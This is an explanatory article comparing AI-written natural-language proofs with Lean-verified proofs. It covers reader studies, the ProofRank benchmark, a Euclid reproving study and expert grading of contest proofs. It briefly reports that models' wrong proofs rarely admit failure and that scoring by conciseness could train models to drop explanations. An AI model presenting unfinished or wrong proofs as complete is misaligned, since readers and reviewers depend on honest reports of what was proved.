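# Can mathematicians read the proofs that AI models write? Natural-language proofs and Lean-verified proofs compared

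## Written proofs and Lean proofs

A mathematical proof is an argument that a theorem must be true, given what mathematicians already accept. Until recently, people wrote nearly all proofs. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now write them too, first for contest problems and since 2026 for research theorems. The models write proofs either as ordinary mathematical papers, in English with formulas, or as code in Lean, a programming language in which a program can check every step.

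Someone has to read a written proof to know whether it is correct, and models can write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. Lean can check a proof's steps without a human, but a proof that passes may still teach nobody anything. So it matters whether people can read the proofs that models write, and how much they still need to read them once a program does the checking.

### What counts as a proof

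A written proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical language, whether a person or a model wrote it, and it leaves out most of its steps. According to Hales's 2008 survey *Formal Proof*, authors skip routine logical steps, assume a great deal of background, and rely on intuition wherever a trained mathematician could turn it into a stricter argument. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who called a proof in practice a sketch with enough detail for a routine translation into a formal proof. The standard therefore depends on a trained reader being able to fill the gaps, and nobody has fixed how much training or how many hours that allows.

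A formal proof has no gaps. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a formal proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each entry Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ". Checking the list takes patience but no insight, because the reader only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or that the two lines it needs appear above it. A computer can do this, which is why Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof by its language, an artificial one that allows only a fixed set of steps and is usually designed so that a machine can verify them.

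Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in Hilbert's format. Bourbaki, the group of mostly French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from set theory, called full formalization "absolutely unrealizable". Hales reports a calculation that supports this view, in which writing the number 1 in Bourbaki's primitive symbols takes over 4 trillion of them. But computers now do most of the writing out, and modern systems let a proof cite an earlier theorem by name instead of copying it in.

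### One theorem in both forms

In 1954 a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton proved that the sum of two even numbers is even, which Hales counts as the start of computer proof. The theorem is small enough to show in full. A written proof takes three lines:

> Let m and n be even integers.
> Then m = 2s and n = 2t for some integers s and t.
> Hence m + n = 2(s + t), which is even.

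The Lean version below adapts one from a tutorial by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The formal statement, which is the theorem as expressed in Lean, runs from `theorem` to `:=`. It means that for integers m and n, if m is even (hypothesis `hm`) and n is even (hypothesis `hn`), then m + n is even. The proof comes after `by`.

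- `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm` unpacks the hypothesis about m. Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form r + r, so this line yields an integer s and the fact `hs` that m = s + s.
- `obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn` does the same for n and yields n = t + t.
- `use s + t` supplies the number whose double should be m + n. What remains to prove is m + n = (s + t) + (s + t).
- `rw [hs, ht]` rewrites m as s + s and n as t + t in that equation.
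- `ring` proves the equation that is left, (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t), by the ordinary laws of algebra.

Somebody who knows the English proof can follow this one after a few minutes of explanation, because the two share an idea: halve both numbers and add the halves. Lean does not require that, however. ZIB also ran Lean's built-in search for a ready-made proof, and the search returned a single line, which reads as follows with the names changed to match:

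```lean
exact Int.even_add.mpr { mp := fun a ↦ hn, mpr := fun a ↦ hm }
```

This line can replace all five. It cites a library theorem that m + n is even exactly when "m is even" and "n is even" are equivalent, and derives that equivalence from the two hypotheses. It is as valid as the longer proof, but the idea of halving is now hidden in the library.

A Lean author can also state a theorem and postpone its proof by writing the placeholder `sorry` after `by`. Lean will compile the file with a warning. `sorry` uses a special axiom which, according to the Lean reference manual, can prove anything and should not appear in a finished proof. A `sorry` in a lemma far from the main theorem is easy to overlook, so Lean has a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. According to the manual, a finished proof may depend on three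 standard axioms, and any other axiom is a reason to look closer.

### Tactics, the kernel and Mathlib

`obtain`, `use`, `rw` and `ring` are tactics, small programs that each write part of a proof term, which is an expression in Lean's underlying logic. In that logic, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The lecture notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* (2026) illustrate this with the rule that P, together with "if P then Q", gives Q. The tactic proof has two lines, `intro f p` and `exact f p`, and produces the term `fun f p => f p`, which takes the function f and the proof p and applies f to p.

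The kernel is the small part of Lean that only accepts or rejects such terms, regardless of where they came from. If a step in a term is wrong, the kernel should reject the term, whether a buggy tactic produced it or a model wrote the whole proof in a way that no person understands. According to the Lean manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. Soundness does depend on the kernel being correct, which is why its designers keep it small.

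A proof term refers to earlier theorems by name instead of containing their proofs, which keeps it from becoming as hopelessly long as Bourbaki feared. The shared library of these theorems is Mathlib. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. Sixty people review contributions, and 28 of them can accept them. Human review is needed because the kernel checks only that a proof proves its formal statement. It cannot check that the statement, or a definition inside it, means what a mathematician would take it to mean, so a misstated theorem can pass.

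Until recently, people wrote Lean proofs by hand, which was slow. Models can now translate written mathematics into a formal language, which is called autoformalization. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) uses the term for work in which the model writes the code with little human input, and calls it semi-autoformalization when a person guides the definitions and statements. He uses autoformalization to check quickly that a theorem is correct, and semi-autoformalization to explore how the parts of a proof or a field fit together. For the deepest understanding of a single theorem, he still recommends that a person lead the formalization, because that person then has to find the best way to state the theorem and the most efficient way to prove it.

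### How models come to write proofs

Most of the models that write these proofs are reasoning models: language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work at length on a problem before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the score can come from comparing a final answer with a known one, from a person or another model grading a written proof, or from Lean, which accepts or rejects a formal proof. Training therefore encourages clear writing only to the extent that the scoring rewards it.

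A reasoning model also produces two kinds of text. It first writes private working, which can run to many pages of trial ideas, abandoned calculations and corrections, and then it submits a proof. Developers often hide the working or show users only a summary. The working is like a mathematician's scratch paper, and the proof is like the journal article. A good, tidy proof can come from messy working. The legibility of the submitted proof is what matters for mathematics, because a reader needs only that text to judge whether the theorem holds.

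### Checkable, followable, explanatory

People who call a proof readable may mean that it is checkable, followable, or explanatory. A proof is checkable if a reader can decide, with reasonable effort, whether each step is right. It is followable if the reader can see how the steps fit into an overall argument. It is explanatory if the reader learns from it why the theorem holds and what else the idea can do. Correctness is separate from all three. A wrong proof can still be checkable, in which case a careful reader will find the mistake.

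D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* gives an example in which the first two come without the third. The theorem is that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on). One proof uses induction. The claim is true for n = 1. If it is true for some n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim is also true for n + 1, and hence for every n. A reader can check each step in seconds, and the plan is clear. But D'Alessandro finds no clue in the proof to why odd numbers are related to squares.

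His other proof uses dots. It starts with a single dot, a square of side 1. Three dots placed around it in an L shape complete a square of side 2, and five more in a larger L complete a square of side 3. The L around a square of side n has n dots along each of two sides and one at the corner, which makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. The reader can therefore see why adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square.

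Not everyone shares this verdict. D'Alessandro notes that the philosophers Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown think inductive proofs typically do explain, while Marc Lange has argued that they never can. Lange points out that an induction could just as well start at 5 and work outwards in both directions. If both inductions were explanatory, the case n = 1 would help explain the case n = 5 and vice versa, but explanations should not be circular. Alan Baker replied that the two inductions may differ in how much they explain, since the one that starts at 5 has to treat two directions separately. "Explanatory" is the most contested of the three words, and two competent readers may disagree about whether it applies to the same proof.

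A proof can also be checkable without being easy to follow. Writing out the proof of the theorem about even numbers in Hilbert's format makes each line trivial to check, but there are so many lines that the plan is hard to see. Other proofs are easy to follow but have a gap. Euclid's first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles that pass through each other's centres, and most people who see the construction feel they know why the sides are equal. But Hales points out that Euclid's axioms do not justify his assumption that the circles meet, so a reader checking every step would get stuck there.

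Whether a proof is checkable also depends on how much effort counts as "reasonable." Frederick Almgren's proof that higher-dimensional soap bubbles are smooth, written without any AI model, runs to 1,728 pages in preprint. Hales, an expert on very long proofs, wrote that he would count himself very fortunate to work through it in a year. Most mathematicians could check a proof like that only in principle.

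### From contest problems to research theorems

In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* describes it as the first AI system to earn a medal-worthy score there. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary prose. Olympiad problems are hard, but they have known solutions of a few pages, and experienced graders are available to mark the proofs.

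Research mathematics followed within about a year. Taylor recalls that in February 2026 autoformalizing a paper was far from trivial and produced extremely poor code. Within a month he and a collaborator had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean, and by November more than a dozen people in his field had verified theirs. In August Rothgang still listed Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that nobody had finished formalizing. By November Anthropic had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, the mathematician Anthropic asked to look at the code ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

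Claimed proofs of new theorems in 2026 also include one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI published as a paper, and one of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared only as Lean code. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, which would take a mathematician almost two years to read at one a day. Fewer than half of them came with any Lean code.

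## What makes a written proof easy or hard to follow

Since the early 2000s, researchers in mathematics education have studied how people read proofs. They have mostly used short, human-written proofs of undergraduate theorems, so their results describe what readers need from any proof. More recently, researchers have measured proofs written by reasoning models, mostly by describing the text without asking readers about it.

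### Filling the gaps

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University while they read six short arguments on a screen. Participants took as long as they liked over each argument and then judged whether it was a valid proof. Four of the six arguments were attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

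Students and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but students spent 55% of it looking at formulas and mathematicians 45%. Mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students, and most of the extra movement was between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock explain this in terms of warrants, the reasons why a line follows from earlier ones. When an author leaves out a warrant, the reader has to notice that the line needs one, work out what it is, and decide whether it holds. To test this explanation, they marked which lines needed a warrant in one nine-line argument and counted how often each reader went from a line back to the previous one and then forward again. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these moves at lines that needed a warrant than at lines that did not, while students made 5.0 more. This is a fairly weak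 test, because six of the eight steps between lines needed a warrant, and someone who looked back more often everywhere would produce a similar pattern. But it suggests that experts spend much of their effort on what the author left out.

Leaving out the reason for a single step can determine whether a reader accepts a proof. One of the arguments starts from n² = 3x, rewrites this as n·n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The missing reason is that a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors. A reader who supplies that fact has a complete proof, but one who thinks the fact is too close to the theorem will object that the argument assumes its conclusion. Five of the 12 mathematicians called this argument valid and seven called it invalid.

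The mathematicians also split 7–5 and 6–6 on two other arguments, although all 12 rejected the three with clear mistakes. The 6–6 split was over a proof about the integral of 1/x. One mathematician complained that she could not tell which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm the author was using. She suspected that the argument worked, but could not check it without knowing those definitions.

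### How far readers agree

Twelve people from one department are a small sample. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) also reports substantial disagreement, among 109 research mathematicians asked about a single argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who accepted it usually still did after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they thought the gap was acceptable and had not simply overlooked it.

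Weber and Czocher (2019) found more agreement in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*. They showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The two results are compatible because mathematicians seem to agree about outright errors and conventional proofs, but disagree about how much an author may leave to the reader.

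How many missing steps mathematicians tolerate also depends on who they think wrote the proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments. They evaluated the same argument differently depending on whether the researchers attributed it to a mathematician or a student. A reader who trusts the author will probably assume that a missing step can be filled in. The researchers did not attribute any argument to an AI model, and it is unclear whether mathematicians would extend that trust to one.

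Judging whether a proof is good is harder still, though how researchers ask may matter. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked mathematicians to assess one proof for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and found widespread disagreement on all four. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same proposition, and found extremely high agreement about which ones explained it better. This agreement contrasts with the philosophers' dispute over whether proofs by induction are explanatory. People may agree more easily about which of two proofs is better than about how good a single proof is, but these two studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

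### Reading in order

Many mathematicians say that they first skim a proof for its structure and then go back for the details. Inglis and Alcock tracked mathematicians' eye movements and did not see this. On average, half of a mathematician's reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line. One participant said afterwards that she typically scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not show this. The proofs were short, so perhaps there was little structure to look for, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, later tracked experts reading whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming.

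In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) told participants either to check proofs or to understand them, and found negligible differences in how they read. If readers mostly work through a proof in order, the author controls when they learn its plan. A proof will be hard to follow if its author introduces twelve lemmas before explaining what they are for, even if each lemma is easy to check.

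A proof is harder to follow when readers have to look back many pages for a fact it uses. Researchers studied this problem in machine-generated proofs before language models could write proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that research as relating legibility to the order of the steps and to the distance between a premise and the step it justifies. Ideally each fact would appear just before its use, but one fact often serves several steps. If steps 3 and 9 both use step 2, moving step 2 next to step 9 would put it after step 3. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Pąk, which shows that improving the legibility of formal proofs by keeping references close is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best order.

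### ProofRank

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) measures several properties of model-written proofs that could affect a reader. Its benchmark, ProofRank, contains 382 challenging high-school-level competition problems in algebra, geometry, combinatorics, number theory and calculus. Each problem has a known final answer, but the models have to write a full proof. The paper tests 13 leading models, and two weak ones for comparison.

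Only correct proofs are counted, and two models are compared only on problems that both solved. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, first checked the final answer and then checked that each step followed. This filter was right on 93.5% of 200 sampled solutions. In ten of its 13 mistakes, it accepted a solution that left out an important step. These mistakes matter here because leaving out a step also makes a proof shorter.

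The measure of verbosity is a compressibility ratio. A model rewrites a proof p to be as short as possible without changing the logical argument, which gives a shortened proof p̃. The ratio is

C(p) = |p| / |p̃|,

where |p| is the number of English words in p, leaving out formulas. Take this padded version of the earlier proof about even numbers:

> We show that the sum of two even integers is even. Let m and n be even integers. By definition, m = 2s and n = 2t for some integers s and t, so m + n = 2s + 2t = 2(s + t). Since s + t is an integer, m + n is even.

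It has 49 words besides the symbols. A shortened version might read:

> Let m and n be even, so m = 2s and n = 2t for some integers s and t. Then m + n = 2(s + t), which is even.

The shortened proof has 14 words, so C(p) = 49/14 = 3.5. Suppose another model's proof had 21 words and was also cut to 14, for a ratio of 1.5. The difference, 2, is 57% of the larger ratio. Petrov and colleagues count any difference above 10% as a win for the more concise proof and anything smaller as a tie. A long proof with nothing to cut has a ratio of 1, so a proof does not score worse just because its subject is complicated.

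For two other measures, GPT-OSS-120B compares two correct proofs of the same problem and picks the better one. Computational ease is the extent to which a proof avoids brute-force algebra, enumeration and casework. Cognitive simplicity depends on how difficult the techniques are and how many non-obvious connections the reader has to make.

The last two measures describe a model's behaviour over several attempts. Diversity is the spread of methods in four attempts at a problem, measured by the entropy H = −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of the model's correct solutions that use method C. H is 0 when all the correct solutions use one method and log 2 when they are split evenly between two. Adaptivity is the ability to prove a result by a method the user names. Petrov and colleagues tested it with 445 combinations of problem and method.

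A statistical model then turns wins and losses into ratings. If one model's rating is g points above another's, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + e^(−g/400)), so a gap of 242 points means winning 65% of comparisons and a gap of 1,800 means winning about 99%. The ratings for seven of the models show how little the measures move together:

| Model | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Problems solved |
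|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 463 | 852 | 1096 | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 60.7% |
| GLM-5 | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 29.3% |

The models differ most in verbosity. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times longer than necessary. It and Gemini 3.7 Flash often restated the goal, spelled out steps in great detail, and repeated the result before giving the final answer. The models differed much less in cognitive simplicity, with the best of the 13 only 242 points above the worst. A reader who switches from Gemini 3.1 Pro to DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore read much less padding but find the ideas only slightly easier.

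Heavy computation burdens readers differently, because they cannot skip it and still check the proof. In geometry, models often replaced a geometric argument with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers. Qwen3.5-397B avoided such calculations more often, so it scored well on computational ease despite solving fewer than a third of the problems. But Petrov and colleagues note that computational proofs are often more rigorous and less likely to leave out a small but important step. Readers who want certainty may therefore have to do more work to check an elegant argument.

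Unfamiliar methods could also slow a reader down. On average, 24% of the models' correct solutions used methods absent from the human solutions that Petrov and colleagues collected, while 31% of the human solutions had no counterpart among the models' solutions. In number theory, the models often used obscure techniques from the literature. The collection of human solutions is incomplete, so the models' methods are not necessarily new, but a reader who knows the usual solutions will sometimes meet a different one.

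A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how readable its proofs are. Across 13 models, the correlation between accuracy and each measure other than adaptivity was between 0.2 and 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The correlation with adaptivity was 0.89, but a strong correlation is expected there because adaptivity counts only correct proofs as successes. The three most accurate models took the top rating on four of the five measures, so a model can be both accurate and readable.

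### Asking for a clearer proof

To reduce padding, Petrov and colleagues asked 11 of the models for shorter proofs. A mild request raised the median conciseness rating by 634 points, and a stronger one by 1,114. The median loss of accuracy was 5.5 percentage points with the mild request and 10.9 with the strong one, and the worst-affected model lost 31.7. The models had started to skip important steps or assert them without proof, so past a certain point, a shorter proof leaves the reader to fill in what is missing.

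Asking for less computation lowered accuracy less, by 2.3 points, and raised the computational-ease rating by a median of 250 points. Asking for an easier argument barely helped. The median gain was 66 points, which means that the new proofs would be judged easier than the old ones in only about 54% of comparisons. Cutting words seems much easier for a model than finding a simpler idea. When all the models received the same request, their ranking mostly stayed the same, so a verbose model remained verbose compared with the others.

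The right length for a proof depends on the reader. Inglis and Alcock suggest that writers could help students by stating more warrants and using fewer symbols, but they warn that detail that helps a weaker student may distract a stronger one. Petrov and colleagues similarly decline to call conciseness good or bad. An expert may want a few lines, a student every step, and someone translating the proof into Lean even more detail.

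Ease of reading is also poor evidence that a proof is correct. Step-3.5-Flash solved only about a third of the problems, but when Petrov and colleagues repeated their comparison with wrong solutions included, its rating rose by 303 points for conciseness and 326 for computational ease. Its wrong solutions often gave high-level arguments that looked simple because they avoided the hard parts of the problem. The five most accurate models received lower ratings than before in 18 of 20 comparisons.

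### How much to trust the ratings

ProofRank used models to judge which proof was simpler and to decide which words could be cut from a proof. It included no test of comprehension, such as asking readers to answer questions about a proof, reconstruct its plan, or apply its idea elsewhere.

Petrov and colleagues compared some of these judgements with people's. Three of the authors and one outside annotator, who had experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared pairs of proofs. Agreement was scored as 100% if two people preferred the same proof, 50% if only one of them had a preference, and 0% if they preferred different proofs, so random answers would score about 50%. On computational ease, people's agreement with each other was 84.8%, and the model judge's agreement with the authors was 82.1%. On cognitive simplicity, the figures were 80.7% and 85.3%. The outside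 annotator saw only 22 pairs for each measure. For these two measures, the judge seems a reasonable substitute for a person with competition experience, but it may not be for a research mathematician or a student.

Annotators agreed about conciseness only 58.2% of the time, hardly better than chance, and they noticed different kinds of redundancy. Petrov and colleagues take this as a reason to use a mechanical ratio, which is fair if the aim is to measure text consistently. But we cannot infer much from a high rating about whether a particular reader will find a proof wordy. The ratio matched the annotators' preferences 59.9% of the time, and they said afterwards that they had often been trying to estimate it themselves. The figure of 3.5 also depends on which model does the shortening. Grok 4.1 Fast cut more than GPT-OSS-120B, although the ranking of models hardly changed.

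The annotators also judged insightfulness, meaning whether a proof introduced ideas that a reader could use elsewhere, which is the closest ProofRank comes to assessing whether a proof is explanatory. Agreement was 85.1%, the highest for any quality, yet the benchmark does not rate models on it. Conciseness was almost unrelated to the other qualities, but this result is weak because the annotators agreed so little on conciseness. A larger comparison of insightfulness would probably be more useful than a better measure of padding for finding out whether people learn anything from model proofs.

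### Reproving Euclid

Li and colleagues looked at the earlier results that a proof relies on, which are less obvious on the page than verbosity or computation. They asked three models to reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a short list of assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 did the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each.

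For each proposition, a model received the statement without Euclid's proof, along with a list of everything it could cite: definitions, postulates (e.g. one can draw a line between any two points), common notions (e.g. things equal to the same thing are equal to each other), and all earlier propositions. It had to write a step-by-step proof and list every item it used. Li and colleagues then compared the items it listed with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid.

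Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists, A and B, using the Jaccard similarity J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average overlap of about 0.68, while the overlap between an Opus run and Heath was about 0.37. Around 40% of Opus's citations went to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. They call this habit "building from the ground up" and suggest that it could explain why mathematicians find model proofs long-winded.

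The models also cited items from further back than Heath did. With the propositions numbered from 1 to 465, the average distance from a proposition to a cited item was 111 places for Opus and 86 for Heath, with medians of 61 and 38. The models' distances were still longer when Li and colleagues counted only citations of other propositions. Based on older research on distant premises, they expect this to make the proofs harder to read, but they did not test it on readers.

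Proposition 5.18 shows the difference at its most extreme, with no citations in common. It states that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that (a + b) : b equals (c + d) : x for some x different from d.
2. Proposition 5.17 allows subtraction within a proportion, so a : b = (c + d − x) : x.
3. Since a : b also equals c : d, Proposition 5.11 gives (c + d − x) : x = c : d.
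4. If x is smaller than d, then c + d − x is larger than c, and Proposition 5.14 implies that x is larger than d, a contradiction. The case where x is larger than d fails in the same way.

The model used Euclid's definition of equal ratios. Under this definition, a : b = c : d if, for all positive whole numbers p and q, pa is greater than, equal to or less than qb exactly when pc is, respectively, greater than, equal to or less than qd. One can check directly from this definition that (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. To compare p(a + b) with qb, subtract pb from both, which leaves pa and (q − p)b. If q is larger than p, the hypothesis that a : b = c : d guarantees the same outcome for c and d. If q is at most p, then p(a + b) is always larger than qb, and p(c + d) is larger than qd for the same reason.

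Euclid's version isn't obviously easier to read. Its rules are convenient, but the reader has to remember three of them and follow a contradiction. It also assumes that a suitable x exists, and none of the three cited propositions provides one. The direct check needs only the definition, although that definition takes some getting used to. Citing foundations may make this proof easier to check while hiding its connection to the familiar rules of proportion.

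### How much of the gap is bookkeeping

A more basic problem with the comparison with Heath is that the models had to list every item they used, while Heath leaves many postulates and common notions unstated. If Heath cites four propositions, and a model gives the same argument but also lists four common notions he took for granted, their overlap is only 4/8 = 0.5. Two runs of a model follow the same listing rule, so this difference doesn't lower their overlap. The 0.68 also compares Opus only with itself, so it measures one model's consistency. Li and colleagues report that different models also generally overlapped more with each other than with Heath, but those models had received the same instruction to list every item.

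The paper's own classification suggests that the effect is large. A model judge sorted the proofs, and two of the paper's authors checked all the errors it flagged and a sample of the rest. About 68% of the final Opus proofs followed the same line of argument as Heath's and differed only in how finely they cited. Another 5% had identical citations, and 27% took a different route. The share that took a different route was only 7% for Fable 5.1 (34 of 465 proofs) but 35% for GPT-6 Astra (161 of 465), which is more variation than a common AI style would suggest.

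Opus cites somewhat more propositions than Heath, although they make up a smaller percentage of its citations. Heath has about four citations per proposition, of which 3.5 are to other propositions. Opus has nearly eight, of which about 4.6 are to other propositions. Opus also cites about three definitions, postulates or common notions per proposition, while Heath cites one every two propositions. Much of that difference could be because Heath uses them without citing them. Checking this would require listing everything his text uses, by the same rule the models followed.

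Some difference would probably remain. The longer distances between propositions do not depend on unstated common notions, and when Opus took a different route from Heath, 47% of the citations that only Opus used were things that Heath's cited results depended on. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model entering the same chain of reasoning at a lower level. But a late proposition can depend on a large part of the earlier books, so evaluating this interpretation would require knowing how often randomly chosen citations would also be things that Heath's cited results depended on.

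Prompting did not stop the model from citing foundations. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer mature, previously proved propositions, but this had a negligible effect (0.047 standard deviations). Presenting the available theorems in a separate table produced a small increase in overlap with Heath, about 0.2 standard deviations. Between 42% and 48% of citations were still to foundations. Li and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to how the model constructs proofs. They may be right, but a model that must report everything it uses will keep reporting common notions however many advanced theorems it cites, so the prompt's failure is weaker evidence of a fixed style than it seems.

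Proofs with more citations are not always longer. Heath's proofs averaged 314 words, Opus's 568 and Fable's 702. GPT-6 Astra's averaged only 375, although it cited foundations even more heavily than Opus. Wordiness and the choice of premises seem to be partly separate, so a developer could presumably change one without the other.

Opus used a different argument from Heath's more often when Heath's proof was long, from 10% of the time for the shortest proofs to 69% for the longest. If this pattern held in modern mathematics, specialists would often meet unfamiliar arguments in the proofs that take longest to read. But research theorems may be different, because the *Elements* is a closed system of 465 propositions that the models had almost certainly seen in training, and Heath is only one human author.

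### Help and motivation

Petrov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Collins and colleagues, *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, which compared the correctness of models' mathematical answers with how helpful people found them. The two were correlated but could diverge substantially. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the size of that divergence may have changed. Perceived helpfulness also differs from comprehension, since a reader can find an explanation helpful and still be unable to use it.

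One thing that readers may miss is motivation, the reason for trying a step in the first place. The nine-line argument in Inglis and Alcock's experiment tries to show that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1. It supposes that p₁, …, pₙ are all of them and then defines a = p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 4. Inglis and Alcock classify this line as needing no warrant, because an author can introduce a definition at any point. Someone checking the proof can simply move on. Someone trying to follow it will want to know why anyone would choose that number. The answer is that a leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and none of the listed primes divides it. (The proof fails anyway, because it later claims that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, and 9 does not.)

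A sentence explaining that choice would help the reader but add nothing to the logical argument. The shortening model in ProofRank could therefore delete it, giving the proof a worse compressibility ratio. Since the ratio counts all removable words alike, a model trained to improve it could learn to omit explanations of its ideas along with padding.

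## Whether readers can tell a correct model proof from a wrong one

All the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's experiment rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, but each argument was short enough to fit on a screen. A model's proof can be a dozen pages long, and its mistakes may be harder to see. Since 2025, experts have graded thousands of model-written proofs, first for contest problems and then for research results.

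### Contest proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 contest problems, most of them at high-school level. Thirteen judges marked the proofs as correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification for each. All the judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They usually had an official solution for comparison, and after the first few hundred proofs they also saw a model's list of possible flaws. They could skip a proof if they found it too convoluted.

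Two judges separately graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%. This estimate is probably too low. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and another careful reader may well overlook the same error. When both judges miss it, they agree, so the mistake does not raise the estimate. Letting judges skip convoluted proofs also lowers the estimate.

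A proof can be wrong even when its final answer is right, so checking the answer gives readers only limited help. On 112 problems with a known answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found the answer about equally often. When a correct proof was also required, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini and almost 30% for o3, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Wrong solutions also rarely carried a warning, as only 114 of more than 1,700 stated that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

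A mark of "incorrect" covers both a nearly complete proof and a worthless one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the 0–7 scale of the major contests. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts graded the proofs. They had experience at the level of national olympiads or the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates. For each problem, they had a marking scheme that a model had written from the official solutions. One scheme, for example, gives two points for a key counting argument and allows at most five points in total if the proof of the final lemma is flawed. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

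The success rates in both studies are out of date. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus found 43% of its proofs correct, and every model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the ProofBench problems. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93.4% of the contest problems in ProofRank, although those are different problems and a model did the grading. The Open Proof Corpus also found that models did much better in prose than in Lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems in ordinary language, while the best Lean model of the time proved less than 19% of the benchmark that the set came from. That comparison predates the very long Lean proofs of 2026. The finding that qualified judges miss errors in proofs of school-level problems, even with a solution in front of them, has probably aged less.

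### First Proof

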